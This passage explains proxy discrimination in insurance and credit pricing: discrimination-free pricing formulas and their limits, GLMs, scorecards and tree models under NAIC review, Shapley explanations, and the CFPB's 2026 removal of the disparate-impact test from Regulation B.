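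A representative sample may also be enough. Lindholm and colleagues show that an analyst can estimate the discrimination-free price directly by weighting each record by P(d) / P(d | x). In the two-area example, each member of group B in N would count 0.45 / 0.10 = 4.5 times, and each member of group A there would count 0.61 times. The weighted average cost in N is then $245, as before. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by the same four researchers, presents a neural network for insurers that know the protected attribute of only some customers.

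The formula can also make a price depend heavily on a few people. Ten people in N supply 45 per cent of the weight in that area's price, so one large claim among them could change it considerably. If nobody from group B lived in N, the insurer could not observe what such a person costs there. Lindholm and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of a girls' college, for which no data on men can exist. The analyst must then either assume that the group difference is the same as elsewhere or drop the variable. The formula has the least data in highly segregated neighbourhoods, where people worry most about proxies for race.

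Zhang and colleagues use a trusted third party to address the privacy problem. The insurer sends it the permitted inputs, possibly in transformed form, along with the claims. The third party holds a deliberately scrambled record of each customer's protected attribute. It fits a separate cost model for each group, averages the predictions with fixed weights and returns the prices, so the insurer never learns anyone's race.

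An insurer that uses scrambled group records must correct for the scrambling. Suppose a computer has randomly switched the recorded group of one customer in five. The records for N will show 74 members of group A, 2 of whom really belong to B, and 26 members of group B, 18 of whom really belong to A. If the insurer applied the formula without correcting for the switches, it would charge about $216 in N and $291 in S, leaving $55 of the $70 proxy effect in place.

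Anyone who knows the error rate can undo this. Let a and b be the true total costs of the two groups in N. The records show costs of $15,000 for the supposed members of A and $6,000 for the supposed members of B, so

0.8a + 0.2b = 15,000 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 6,000

The solution is a = 18,000 and b = 3,000. The same calculation on the number of customers gives 90 and 10, which recovers the true averages of $200 and $300. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for estimators that work with any model, whether the third party knows the error rate or has to estimate it. The random errors make the estimates less precise, so the third party needs more data. The guarantees apply to errors with a known structure, but race estimated from surnames and addresses contains a different kind of error, which depends on where people live.

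### Why group averages still differ

After the correction, members of group B still pay more on average than members of group A ($263 versus $249), because more of group B lives in the costlier area. Someone who judges prices by their effect on each group would find the correction insufficient. It narrows the gap from $64 to $14 in this example, but it is not guaranteed to narrow the gap in general.

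Lindholm and colleagues reply that avoiding proxy discrimination, which concerns how an insurer calculates a price, is a different goal from demographic parity, which means equal average prices across groups. Suppose a second insurer also charges $245 in N and $265 in S and has equally many customers in the two areas, but group A makes up 55 per cent of customers in each. The two groups then pay the same average price, $255. The second insurer therefore satisfies demographic parity and the first does not, although every customer would get the same quote from both.

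Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, use a similar pair of insurers to argue that a parity rule would distort the market. One company could use a rating factor that the other had to give up, solely because their customers differed. In the two-area example, where area is the only input, a parity rule would force the insurer to charge everyone $255 and ignore a real difference in cost.

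Removing a proxy effect can also conflict with demographic parity. Suppose instead that S is the cheaper area, where group A costs $130 and group B costs $230. An insurer that ignores group membership now charges $210 in both areas, because the lower risk in S exactly offsets its larger share of group B. Both groups pay the same, which satisfies demographic parity, but the prices still contain a proxy effect. Removing it gives prices of $245 in N and $175 in S. Group A then pays $232 on average and group B pays $183, even though group A costs the insurer less. A regulator would have to choose between equal average prices and prices in which area counts only for its own effect.

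Some statisticians equalise the groups by adjusting the inputs instead. In one simulation in *What is fair?*, female customers are 35 years old on average and male customers are 45. A technique called optimal transport adds five years to each woman's age and subtracts five from each man's before the insurer fits its model. The insurer can then no longer infer sex from age, and the two sexes pay the same on average. But the insurer must know each customer's sex to adjust their age, and a woman and a man of the same age get different quotes. Lindholm and colleagues observe that this removes proxy discrimination by introducing direct discrimination, unless the insurer can justify the adjusted age as a meaningful measure in its own right.

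They conclude that demographic parity is not a reasonable requirement for insurance, but they still advise companies to monitor the gaps between groups. A device in the car might show that someone often drives at night, which could predict accidents so well that knowing race would not improve the prediction. The formula would then leave the price unchanged. Yet members of one racial group may drive at night more often because of the jobs open to them. The formula can't settle whether that should affect their premiums, because it is applied after someone has decided which risk factors are acceptable. An insurer that uses it could still face a disparate impact claim where the law allows one.

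### Cross-subsidies and adverse selection

Under the discrimination-free price, members of group A pay $249 on average but cost the insurer $204. This $45 subsidy is about twice the $22 they overpay under the unawareness price. Insurers can reasonably object that the correction moves premiums further from actuarial fairness.

However, any ban on using group membership creates such a subsidy. The insurer still has to collect the extra $100 that each member of group B costs, and the pricing rule determines who pays it. Under the unawareness price, people who live near group B pay much of it. The 20 members of group A in S pay $300 although they cost $220. The discrimination-free price spreads the extra cost evenly over all customers, so these 20 people pay $265, while members of group A in N pay $245 instead of the $210 they pay under the unawareness price.

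Adverse selection is a more serious practical problem. The average customer in N costs $210 and pays $245, while the average customer in S costs $300 and pays $265. A competitor that still used unawareness prices could offer $210 in N and take all the customers there. The insurer using discrimination-free prices would be left with S, where it loses an average of $35 per customer.

A law requiring every insurer to use the formula would stop this undercutting, but insuring people in S would still be unprofitable. Insurers would have a reason to advertise only in N and to find excuses to reject applicants from S, where most of group B lives. To try to prevent this return to redlining, a regulator could require insurers to accept all applicants or make companies with low-risk customers compensate the others. Ireland's private health insurers, which charge the same premium within a plan regardless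 of a person's health, depend on such a compensation scheme, as Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) note in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*.

The insurer would pay out 86 per cent of its premiums in N and 113 per cent in S. A regulator who compared these loss ratios, the industry's usual measure, would conclude that the insurer overcharged N and undercharged S. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination-free prices typically do not match the average cost of the customers who pay them, and they leave the economic consequences to further research.

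Removing the proxy effect may reduce accuracy only modestly. In the simulation with men and women of different ages, the mean squared error was 100 for the best-estimate price, all of it from unavoidable randomness in claims. It was 197 for the unawareness price and 218 for the discrimination-free price. The ban on using sex therefore added 97 to the error, and removing the proxy effect added another 21. Removing the proxy effect adds much more error in the two-area example, because area reveals so much about group membership.

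### Later price optimisation

The formula estimates claims costs, which the insurer then has to turn into a price. Price optimisation at that stage can widen the gap again. Suppose people in S compare fewer quotes, so the insurer adds 5 per cent in N and 25 per cent in S. The prices become $257 and $331. That is a gap of $74, compared with the original $90, even though the cost model contains no proxy.

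Huang and Hooker cite research from 2025 showing that customers' responses and price optimisation can undo fairness built into a cost model. They therefore recommend testing the prices that customers face, as their audit of Illinois quotes did. Lindholm and colleagues add that an insurer may charge extra for uncertainty. If the insurer has little data on a group, this charge could raise the group's premiums even when the estimate of its average cost is free of proxies. Both problems arise outside the formula, so a regulator who approves the cost model cannot assume that the final prices will have the same properties.

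### Trading accuracy against several kinds of fairness

Insurers usually have to consider more than one protected attribute and more than one idea of fairness. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) extends the approach to several protected attributes by using a barycentre, which is a kind of average of probability distributions. Boonen and colleagues instead treat fairness as several goals that compete with accuracy. They score each pricing model on four measures:

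- the accuracy of its predictions
- the ratio of women's average premium to men's
- how sharply premiums change between customers whose permitted characteristics are nearly the same
- the estimated effect of a customer's sex on the premium, with other characteristics held similar

In the two-area example, group A's average premium is 0.78 times group B's under the unawareness price and 0.95 times under the discrimination-free price. A model can do well on this ratio but badly on another measure. Boonen and colleagues found that the method with the most equal group averages did not do best on the two measures of individual treatment. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted claims more accurately than a generalised linear model but made the disparities larger.

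They therefore combined several models and used a search algorithm to find the Pareto front, the set of mixtures that could not improve on one measure without getting worse on another. A second procedure then selected a compromise from this set that was more balanced than any single model. The analysis covers only expected claims and leaves out competition between insurers. The final choice also depends on how the selection procedure weights each goal, which is a policy decision even when a computer carries it out.

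*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, October 2026) sets out how much accuracy such compromises must lose. It splits pricing into three steps: sorting customers into classes, averaging the expected costs within each class, and moving money between classes. In the two-area example, charging each customer exactly their own expected cost takes four classes, each containing only one group. Merging these into the two areas mixes the groups and produces the unawareness prices, with a typical error of $35. Adding $35 to the price in N and subtracting $35 in S then gives the discrimination-free prices, with a typical error of $50. Moving $45 instead of $35 equalises the groups completely and raises the error to $57.

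Hansen and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable. If a regulator requires the classes to be more alike in group make-up than individual pricing allows, some customers must pay more or less than their expected cost, and the paper gives a minimum for this error. They also show that two ways of sorting customers can separate the groups to the same degree but require very different errors to reach the same target for group averages. A regulator who knows only how segregated an insurer's classes are therefore cannot tell how much accuracy would be lost by closing the gap.

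## Generalised linear models and decision trees under regulatory review

Calculating a discrimination-free price requires data on race, which American insurance regulators rarely have when they review a company's rates. They often do have the pricing formula and the insurer's account of how it built the model. For most car and home insurance, the formula comes from a generalised linear model (GLM), so a reviewer can look up how each input affects the premium. Many lenders use scorecards that are just as easy to read. This openness supports the common argument that a company can show it does not discriminate if anyone can inspect its model and race is not in it.

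### How a GLM produces a premium

The analyst chooses a quantity to predict, such as the annual cost of a customer's claims, and a probability distribution that suits it. Like other regressions, the model adds up weighted inputs. A fixed function, called the link, relates this sum to the expected cost. With a logarithm as the link, the formula is

log(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

where each x is an input and each β is a weight. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the same formula gives a base amount and a series of multipliers:

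expected cost = e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂) × e^(β₃x₃)

Suppose the base is $400. A driver lives in a territory with a factor of 1.20, gets a factor of 0.90 for having no recent claims and owns a car with a factor of 1.10. Before expenses and profit, the premium is

400 × 1.20 × 0.90 × 1.10 = $475.20

A reviewer can see that the territory adds 20 per cent, and that the same driver would pay $396 in a territory with a factor of 1.

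A GLM also adjusts each weight for the other inputs. If drivers without claims mostly live in territories with low claim costs, a simple comparison of averages will attribute part of the territory's effect to their clean records. A GLM that includes both inputs can separate the two effects, but it cannot adjust for variables the insurer has left out.

### Scorecards and small trees in credit

A credit scorecard usually comes from a logistic regression, a GLM that predicts a probability. The lender converts the weights into whole points so that staff can add them up. For example, a lender might start every applicant at 520 and add points from this table:

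| Input | Most points | Middle | No points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none: 60 | one: 20 | two or more |
| Share of card limit in use | under 30%: 40 | 30–75%: 20 | over 75% |
| Age of oldest account | over 10 years: 40 | 3–10 years: 20 | under 3 years |

An applicant with one missed payment, half of the card limit in use and a 12-year-old account scores 520 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 600. Suppose the lender has set the scale so that 20 borrowers repay for each one who defaults at a score of 600, and every 20 extra points double those odds. This applicant's chance of default is then 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. Without the missed payment, the score would be 640 and the chance of default 1.2 per cent.

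A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of questions. This one has three splits:

1. Has the applicant missed two or more payments in the past two years? If so, refuse.
2. If not, is more than 75 per cent of the card limit in use? If it is not, approve.
3. If it is, is the oldest account at least three years old? If so, approve. Otherwise, refuse.

In the tree, the age of the account matters only for applicants who reach the third question, whereas the scorecard gives every applicant the same points for a given account age. Trees can therefore capture combinations of circumstances that a simple scorecard misses. Random forests and gradient boosting machines combine the predictions of many trees, often hundreds. A person could read any one tree but could not work out their combined effect by reading them all.

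### What insurance reviewers ask for

State regulators coordinate their work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has no authority over insurers. Many state insurance departments have no actuary on staff, so the NAIC wrote them a guide, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020). It covers generalised linear models in car and home insurance and lists dozens of items that a reviewer might request. Reviewers need the level 1 items to begin a review and usually request level 4 items only if they have serious concerns. *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) does the same for random forests and gradient boosting machines.

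| Item | Level for GLMs | Level for tree-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of every variable | 1 | 1 |
| Rational explanation of each variable's effect | 3 | 1 |
| Correlations among the inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Sample customers with the model's output | 4 | 2 |
| Variables that the insurer considered but did not use | 4 | 4 |

For a GLM, the reviewer also examines the weights and their statistical significance, and questions a variable if its p-value is above 0.05. The list of unused variables helps a reviewer judge whether a result is a fluke. If an insurer tests 1,000 useless variables, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.001.

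For a tree-based model, the insurer supplies at least one graph per variable showing how predictions change as that variable changes, and explains why the pattern makes sense. The reviewer also asks how many trees the model contains and how deep they are. The NAIC considers a depth of eight or more splits extremely high.

The insurer must also explain any differences between the model's output and the prices it files. For example, the model might produce a territory factor of 1.20 while the insurer files 1.15 to reduce the increase for existing customers. The NAIC considers this explanation especially important when such changes affect one group of consumers more than another.

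The 2020 guide gives reviewers much less help with proxies. It suggests asking, at level 1, how an insurer checked that outside data lacked "obvious correlation to protected classes", but it doesn't specify a test. The correlation table covers only the model's inputs, which do not include race. The NAIC left guidance on identifying proxies and minimising disparate impact for possible later work. Insurers had opposed such standards in the draft. NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, argued that requiring them for all rating factors had "no basis in controlling law" and that a white paper could not impose them.

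The guide for trees includes possible proxies among the variables for which a reviewer should compare the model's average prediction with the average in the data. That comparison can reveal a variable that fits claims badly. However, an effective proxy would pass, because group membership predicts claims and so the proxy fits them well.

The NAIC also has a team that reviews models free of charge at a state's request. Under a draft manual from June 2025, the NAIC (2025) would limit each state to two new models a month and concentrate on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors active in at least ten states. The team does not recommend accepting or rejecting a model. It also does not analyse whether variables correlate with unlawful characteristics or have a disparate impact, so a state that wants this analysis has to do its own.

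### What reading a model can prove

The best argument for readable models is that they help a company justify a gap between groups, as it must once someone has found one. In *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) point out that if nobody can identify the variables behind a gap, it may be impractical to show a business reason for them. A lender with a scorecard can name missed payments as one of those variables and defend the points it assigns to them.

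By reading a model, an outsider can also confirm directly that race is not an input and see the size and direction of every weight. They can recalculate any decision and notice a strange rule, such as a penalty for having an old account. But even a GLM can use the output of a hidden model as an input. The NAIC tells reviewers to examine such sub-models too, while acknowledging that regulators may be unable to get the data behind credit scores or driving-behaviour scores.

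The weights in a generalised linear model (GLM) do not show whether the remaining inputs carry information about race. Suppose half of an insurer's customers live in the north, where claims average $480 a year per customer, and half live in the south, where they average $400. Renting a home has no effect on claims, but 70 per cent of northern customers rent and only 30 per cent of southern ones do. A GLM that includes territory gives renting a factor of 1.00. If the insurer removes territory from the model, renters average 0.7 × 480 + 0.3 × 400 = $456 in claims and homeowners average $424. Renting then gets a factor of 456 / 424, or about 1.08.

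A reviewer would see the factor for renting clearly. With enough customers, it would be statistically significant, and the insurer could offer a plausible explanation, perhaps that renters more often park on the street. But the reviewer could not tell from the model that renting was a proxy for territory.

Suppose that 80 per cent of northern drivers and 20 per cent of southern drivers belong to a minority group, whether they rent or own. With territory in the model, minority drivers pay $48 more on average. Removing territory cuts the gap to about $8, because whether someone rents is a poor guide to where they live. But if the other inputs together identified the right territory for 95 per cent of drivers, $39 of the gap would remain. In this example, the share of the gap that remains is (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy with which the other inputs identify the territory. The reviewer can't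 calculate a from the weights, because it depends on how the inputs are distributed among customers. Each input may also contribute only a little to that accuracy.

An analyst also can't tell from a variable's weight why the variable predicts claims. Testing the clothing-store variable means adding sex to the regression, which requires data from outside the model.

An auditor can test prices without reading the model. Huang and Hooker estimated price gaps for 34 Illinois insurers from quotes alone. An auditor with access to the model's formula can run more tests, generate unlimited quotes and look for the cause of a gap, but still has to compare results across groups.

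### Experiments with restricted inputs

In *The Input Fallacy*, the law professor Gillis (2022) criticises judging an algorithm by its inputs. Her evidence comes from a simulation based on mortgage records from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. In the simulation, which her slides *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis, 2023) describe, an imaginary lender fits a model to 2,000 past customers and uses it to predict the risk of 2,000 new ones. An observer can then compare the predictions for different racial groups under different rules about inputs.

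Gillis found that race could still affect the model's predictions after it was removed from the inputs. Limiting the model to approved inputs can have little effect on the gap between groups, or even widen it, and adding race can sometimes narrow it. Gillis simulated the defaults, so the exercise shows that these effects can happen but not how large they are in real lending.

Using race in a model can help a disadvantaged group. Suppose group A has 100 borrowers. Ten have no credit history and default at a rate of 12 per cent, while the other 90 default at 4 per cent. Group B also has 100 borrowers, of whom 50 have no credit history because few banks operate where they live. Borrowers in group B default at 5 per cent whether or not they have a credit history. A model that ignores group membership predicts a default rate of 6.2 per cent for people without a credit history and 4.4 per cent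 for everyone else. Its average prediction is 4.5 per cent for group A and 5.3 per cent for group B. If the model includes group membership, it no longer predicts more defaults for people in group B who lack a history. The averages become 4.8 and 5.0 per cent, which reduces the gap from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points.

An American lender could not lawfully set prices this way, because using race openly is disparate treatment. But the example shows that a readable model without race can overstate some people's risk when an input means something different for them. A reviewer reading that model would see only a sensible-looking penalty for having no credit history.

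### Flexibility and the inference of race

A more complex model might widen racial gaps because it infers race from other inputs, or because it fits the relationship between legitimate inputs and default more closely. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects. They predicted defaults on US mortgages with logistic regression and with machine learning, and compared each borrower's predicted risk under the two methods. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

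In an article for VoxEU, the researchers attributed most of the unequal effect to machine learning's flexibility rather than to the inference of race. In their calculations, machine learning made interest rates more unequal among borrowers who received mortgages. But it benefited disadvantaged groups in mortgage approval decisions, which a regulator who looked only at interest rates would miss.

Suppose a lender has 100 low-income, 100 middle-income and 100 high-income borrowers, with true default rates of 10, 4 and 4 per cent respectively. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 9, 6 and 3 per cent. A decision tree is flexible enough to match the true rates exactly. Compared with the line, it raises the predicted risk of low-income and high-income borrowers by one percentage point each and lowers that of middle-income borrowers by two.

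Group B has 60 of the low-income borrowers, 20 of the middle-income ones and 20 of the high-income ones. Group A has the rest. Switching to the tree raises group B's average predicted default rate from 7.2 to 7.6 per cent and lowers group A's from 5.4 to 5.2 per cent. The gap grows from 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, although the tree uses only income and does not infer anyone's group.

Looking for proxies would not remove this kind of gap. An analyst can tell the two effects apart by adding race to the traditional model. If its predictions hardly improve, inferring race cannot explain much of the complex model's advantage. The finding also complicates the case for simple models, because the straight line in the example is easier on group B as a result of being wrong about low-income borrowers, and it overcharges all middle-income borrowers, including those in group B.

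### Credit scores and the racial make-up of ZIP codes

Sandy and colleagues, economic consultants, tested VantageScore, a widely used credit score whose exact formula is secret. They obtained scores and credit records for 497,949 people in North Carolina in March 2010. They did not know anyone's race, so they used the racial make-up of each person's ZIP code instead.

The researchers first fitted a linear regression of the score on 13 measures, such as the share of accounts always paid on time and the number of recent applications for credit, which explained about 75 per cent of the variation in scores. They then added the racial make-up of the ZIP code. Among people with the same credit measures, those in a ZIP code where 45.2 per cent of residents were Black (the 90th percentile in the sample) scored an average of 9.2 points lower, on a scale from 300 to 850, than those in a ZIP code where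 3.5 per cent were Black (the 10th percentile). The difference was 8.7 points when the researchers used the racial make-up of mortgage applicants instead, and between 4 and 5 points among people who had a mortgage.

For comparison, the average score was 648 for the tenth of people living in ZIP codes with the lowest share of white mortgage applicants, and 708 for the tenth living in ZIP codes with the highest share. Most of that 60-point difference therefore seems to reflect the measured credit records. A 9-point difference is modest but could matter to someone close to a lender's cut-off.

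The 9.2-point gap does not establish that the score uses location or race. VantageScore's published input categories do not include address. The regression leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, and the credit-record details it omits may differ between neighbourhoods. Approximating a nonlinear formula with a linear regression could also produce such a gap.

In a second test, the researchers fitted the regression only to 15,360 people in ZIP codes where at least 97.1 per cent of mortgage applicants were white. They used the weights to predict scores in the ZIP codes with the highest Black shares. The average prediction was 658.7, compared with 658.9 using weights from the whole sample. Sandy and colleagues concluded that the credit measures were unlikely to be proxies for race.

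This test is weaker than it looks because the regression predicts the score rather than repayment. VantageScore applies one formula to everybody, so refitting the regression in mostly white areas should recover roughly the same weights, even if the formula picked up racial differences when VantageScore first fitted it to repayment data. The Federal Reserve's 2007 study avoided this problem by re-estimating its own model on loan performance within a single racial group.

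### Explaining a complex model afterwards

The North Carolina regression is also a post-hoc explanation, which uses a second method to describe a model's output. The researchers used a readable formula to approximate a hidden one. Their formula roughly reproduced the importance that VantageScore assigns to each category of input. Payment history, for instance, came first in both, with a partial R² of 0.51 in the regression and a published weight of 40 per cent. But the approximation could still be badly wrong about an individual's score.

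Shapley values are a more precise method for explaining a single prediction. They divide the difference between that prediction and a baseline among the inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the results over every possible order. For the driver who pays $475.20 instead of the base of $400, the three inputs have these values:

- **Territory:** +$79.73
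- **No recent claims:** −$46.27
- **Vehicle:** +$41.73

The factors' contributions add up to the full difference of $75.20. Territory's contribution is not exactly $80 because the dollar value of a 20 per cent increase depends on which other factors the method has already applied. The same calculation works for a forest of hundreds of trees, although software usually has to take shortcuts when there are many inputs.

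When inputs are correlated, the share of a price attributed to each one depends on which version of the attribution method is used. Suppose a model charges $480 in the north and $400 in the south, regardless of whether drivers rent. Half the drivers live in each area, every northern driver rents, and no southern driver does. The average price is $440, so northern drivers pay $40 more than average. One version of the method varies each input independently and attributes all $40 to territory. Another accounts for the correlation and attributes $20 to territory and $20 to renting, even though the model doesn't use renting as an input.

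Both versions of the Shapley value are mathematically valid. The first describes how the pricing formula works, and the second describes what each fact reveals about the likely price. A company whose prices differ sharply by race could truthfully report a Shapley value of zero for race under the first version, because race is not an input.

Partial dependence plots, another option in the NAIC's guidance for trees, have a related weakness. To draw one, an analyst sets a variable to the same value for every customer, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. The NAIC warns reviewers that the method assumes the variable is independent of the others. If it isn't, the averages may include predictions for rare or impossible customers, such as 18-year-olds with 20 years of driving experience.

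### Constrained models and the cost in accuracy

A company can instead use a flexible model that people can still read. A generalised additive model replaces each straight-line term in a GLM with a curve. An explainable boosting machine is a version that learns the curves from many small trees and can add a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs:

g(expected cost) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

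where g is the link. A reviewer can look at a graph of each curve and a coloured grid for each pair. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these pictures contain the whole model, so nothing is lost in the approximation. In the example with three income levels, a single curve would match the true default rates of 10, 4 and 4 per cent as well as a tree does.

An explainable boosting machine loses little accuracy if most inputs act separately or in pairs. It loses more if risk depends on combinations of three or more, as when a long commute is dangerous only for young drivers with powerful cars. The comparison by Boonen and colleagues is between two extremes, XGBoost and a GLM, and an additive model could recover part of XGBoost's advantage.

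Like a GLM, a constrained model would show exactly how renting affects the price, but not whether renting stands in for territory or race. Its extra flexibility might also help it pick up a proxy that a straight line would miss.

### Whether regulators require interpretable models

US insurance regulators do not generally require a GLM. In slides from December 2021, the NAIC (2021) called GLMs the industry standard but noted that some insurers filed additive models, tree-based models and neural networks, the last mostly to produce scores from images. Its team had already reviewed such models without formal guidance. Guidance on tree-based models followed in summer 2022 and on additive models in spring 2023 (NAIC, 2024). The Arizona DIFI's *Predictive Modeling Checklist* for filings covers decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting machines as well as GLMs. Insurers do have to explain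 why they chose a type of model, and reviewers are more familiar with GLMs, which creates some practical pressure to use them.

For 15 years, the main American guidance on models for banks was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not prescribe any type of model. The agencies say banks should check that a model's design is sound, and suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may sometimes be more practical than examining the underlying theory. They treat complexity as a source of risk that calls for more careful testing.

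The guidance is also not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a bank could follow it closely and still use a scorecard that contains a proxy for race.

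On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also announced a planned request for information on how banks use AI.

Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, sets out principles for managing the risk of models, including machine learning, without prescribing a type of model. Other rules require explanations of particular decisions. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and European Union law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions. Producing explanations accurate enough to meet those duties is easier with a scorecard than with a complex model. But even accurate reasons explain only one person's result, so a regulator looking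 for discrimination still has to compare the results of many people.

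## Regulation B: what US federal law asks of lenders

Federal law forbids American banks to score applicants on race or to deliberately choose a stand-in for it, but it does not require them to remove every variable that carries information about race. Until July 2026, the main federal regulation on credit discrimination also recognised disparate impact. That standard still applies to mortgages and under some state laws, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits are seeking to restore it to the regulation.

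### Which attributes a scoring model may use

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it amended the law to add race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Act covers business as well as consumer credit. The Federal Reserve wrote the rules that implement it, known as Regulation B. In 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a new federal agency, took over writing the rules for lenders other than most car dealers.

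Under Regulation B, age is the only protected attribute that a lender may use as a variable in a credit scoring system. The lender must derive the system from data, show that it is statistically sound and revalidate it periodically. It may not count age against an elderly applicant, defined as anyone aged 62 or over. A scorecard could therefore give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old because of age, but it could not lower a 70-year-old's score for that reason. A loan officer who judges applications without such a system may consider age only where it bears on a specific aspect of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant will retire before repaying the loan.

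This ban does not cover neutral variables that correlate with a protected attribute. A lender may use length of credit history in a scoring model, although the Federal Reserve found that it partly tracks age, and Regulation B does not forbid the use of ZIP codes.

The ban creates a problem for anyone who wants to apply the discrimination-free pricing formula to credit, because the analyst must first fit a model that includes race. Regulation B has no exception for this use, so a lender that tried the method to remove a proxy would be taking a legal risk.

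### The three steps of the effects test

From 1977, Regulation B also recognised the effects test, the name that credit regulators gave to disparate impact. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven link to the jobs. The old commentary on Regulation B, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces, applied the same reasoning to lenders. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.) The test has three steps:

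1. Does the practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. If so, does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could the lender meet that need as well by means that have a less unequal effect?

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to a lender whose model includes ZIP code, and it approves 600 of the white applicants and 400 of the Black applicants. The gap in approval rates satisfies the first step. Of the approved borrowers, 4 per cent default. The lender replies that 5 per cent would default if it dropped ZIP code and approved the same number of people. Avoiding those extra defaults is a legitimate business reason for keeping ZIP code.

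A challenger then produces a model that uses bank-account records instead of ZIP codes. It approves 590 white and 480 Black applicants, and the default rate is still 4 per cent. The lender would probably lose at the third step, even though its ZIP codes predict default and it never meant to harm anyone. If no such alternative existed, the lender could probably have kept the ZIP codes. The effects test therefore did not always require lenders to remove proxies, but it gave them a reason to look for a less discriminatory model before someone else found one.

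### The rule of April 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed this standard from the regulation. It deleted the reference to the effects test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for one. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute.

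This removes disparate impact but keeps disparate treatment, so redlining is still illegal. A lender's use of a variable like the clothing-store one generally no longer violates Regulation B, because nobody intended the discrimination.

The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, which used to cover acts and practices. It now covers only words and images that a lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected attribute. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges the rule, the ban no longer covers decisions about where to advertise or open branches. This matters for proxies because a lender can use ZIP codes to choose who sees an offer as well as who gets a loan. The CFPB acknowledged that lenders may leave some groups out of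 their advertising campaigns.

In its analysis of costs and benefits, the CFPB expected lenders to save money on testing their models, documenting business reasons and evaluating alternatives. It accepted that some consumers might be refused credit or pay more as a result. It thought these effects could be "severely limited", since lenders must still comply with the Fair Housing Act and state laws. This also limits the savings, because a lender that still needs to test its models for other reasons must keep paying for the tests. The CFPB did not have the data to estimate the savings or the effects on consumers.

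### A lender that knows the effect of its ZIP codes

Suppose the lender's executives in the example learn from its own figures, before launching the model, that ZIP codes improve the prediction of default and that the model will approve far fewer Black applicants. They keep the ZIP codes because they want fewer defaults. The alternative model would probably have decided the case under the effects test, but the outcome under the new rule depends on whether knowing about an effect is the same as intending it.

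The CFPB did not define "intention". In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a veterans' hiring preference that excluded most women, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the new commentary the same way, the lender is probably safe.

The answer changes if the executives had wanted to use race to predict default, learned that they couldn't, and picked ZIP codes as the closest substitute. Their motive would still be profit, but ZIP codes would look like an intentional proxy because the executives chose them for the racial information they carry.

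Both versions of the story could produce the same model, with the same weight on every ZIP code, so an examiner could not tell the lawful version from the unlawful one by the formula alone. The useful evidence would be emails, test results and records of the alternatives the lender rejected.

The case is harder when a lender keeps using a variable after discovering that it predicts default only because it tracks race. The lender can no longer say it uses the variable for some other information. A plaintiff could argue that the lender is now intentionally using a proxy, but the commentary is too new for courts to have settled the question.

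Statistics can still help prove intent. Industry groups asked the CFPB to state that a statistical gap alone is not enough to establish disparate treatment. The agency declined, saying that courts are better placed to decide what evidence is enough.

### Whether lenders may still check for racial gaps

Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race, which lenders need to know to measure racial gaps. The main exception is mortgages, where federal rules require lenders to request this information. Lenders may also collect it for a self-test, a study designed to check their compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but may not use it to judge creditworthiness.

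Federal data on small-business lending will also be less detailed than planned. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a rule of 1 May 2026 removed prices, reasons for refusal, and detailed racial and ethnic categories from the information lenders must collect. Without the prices and reasons for refusal, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a gap between groups reflects differences in risk.

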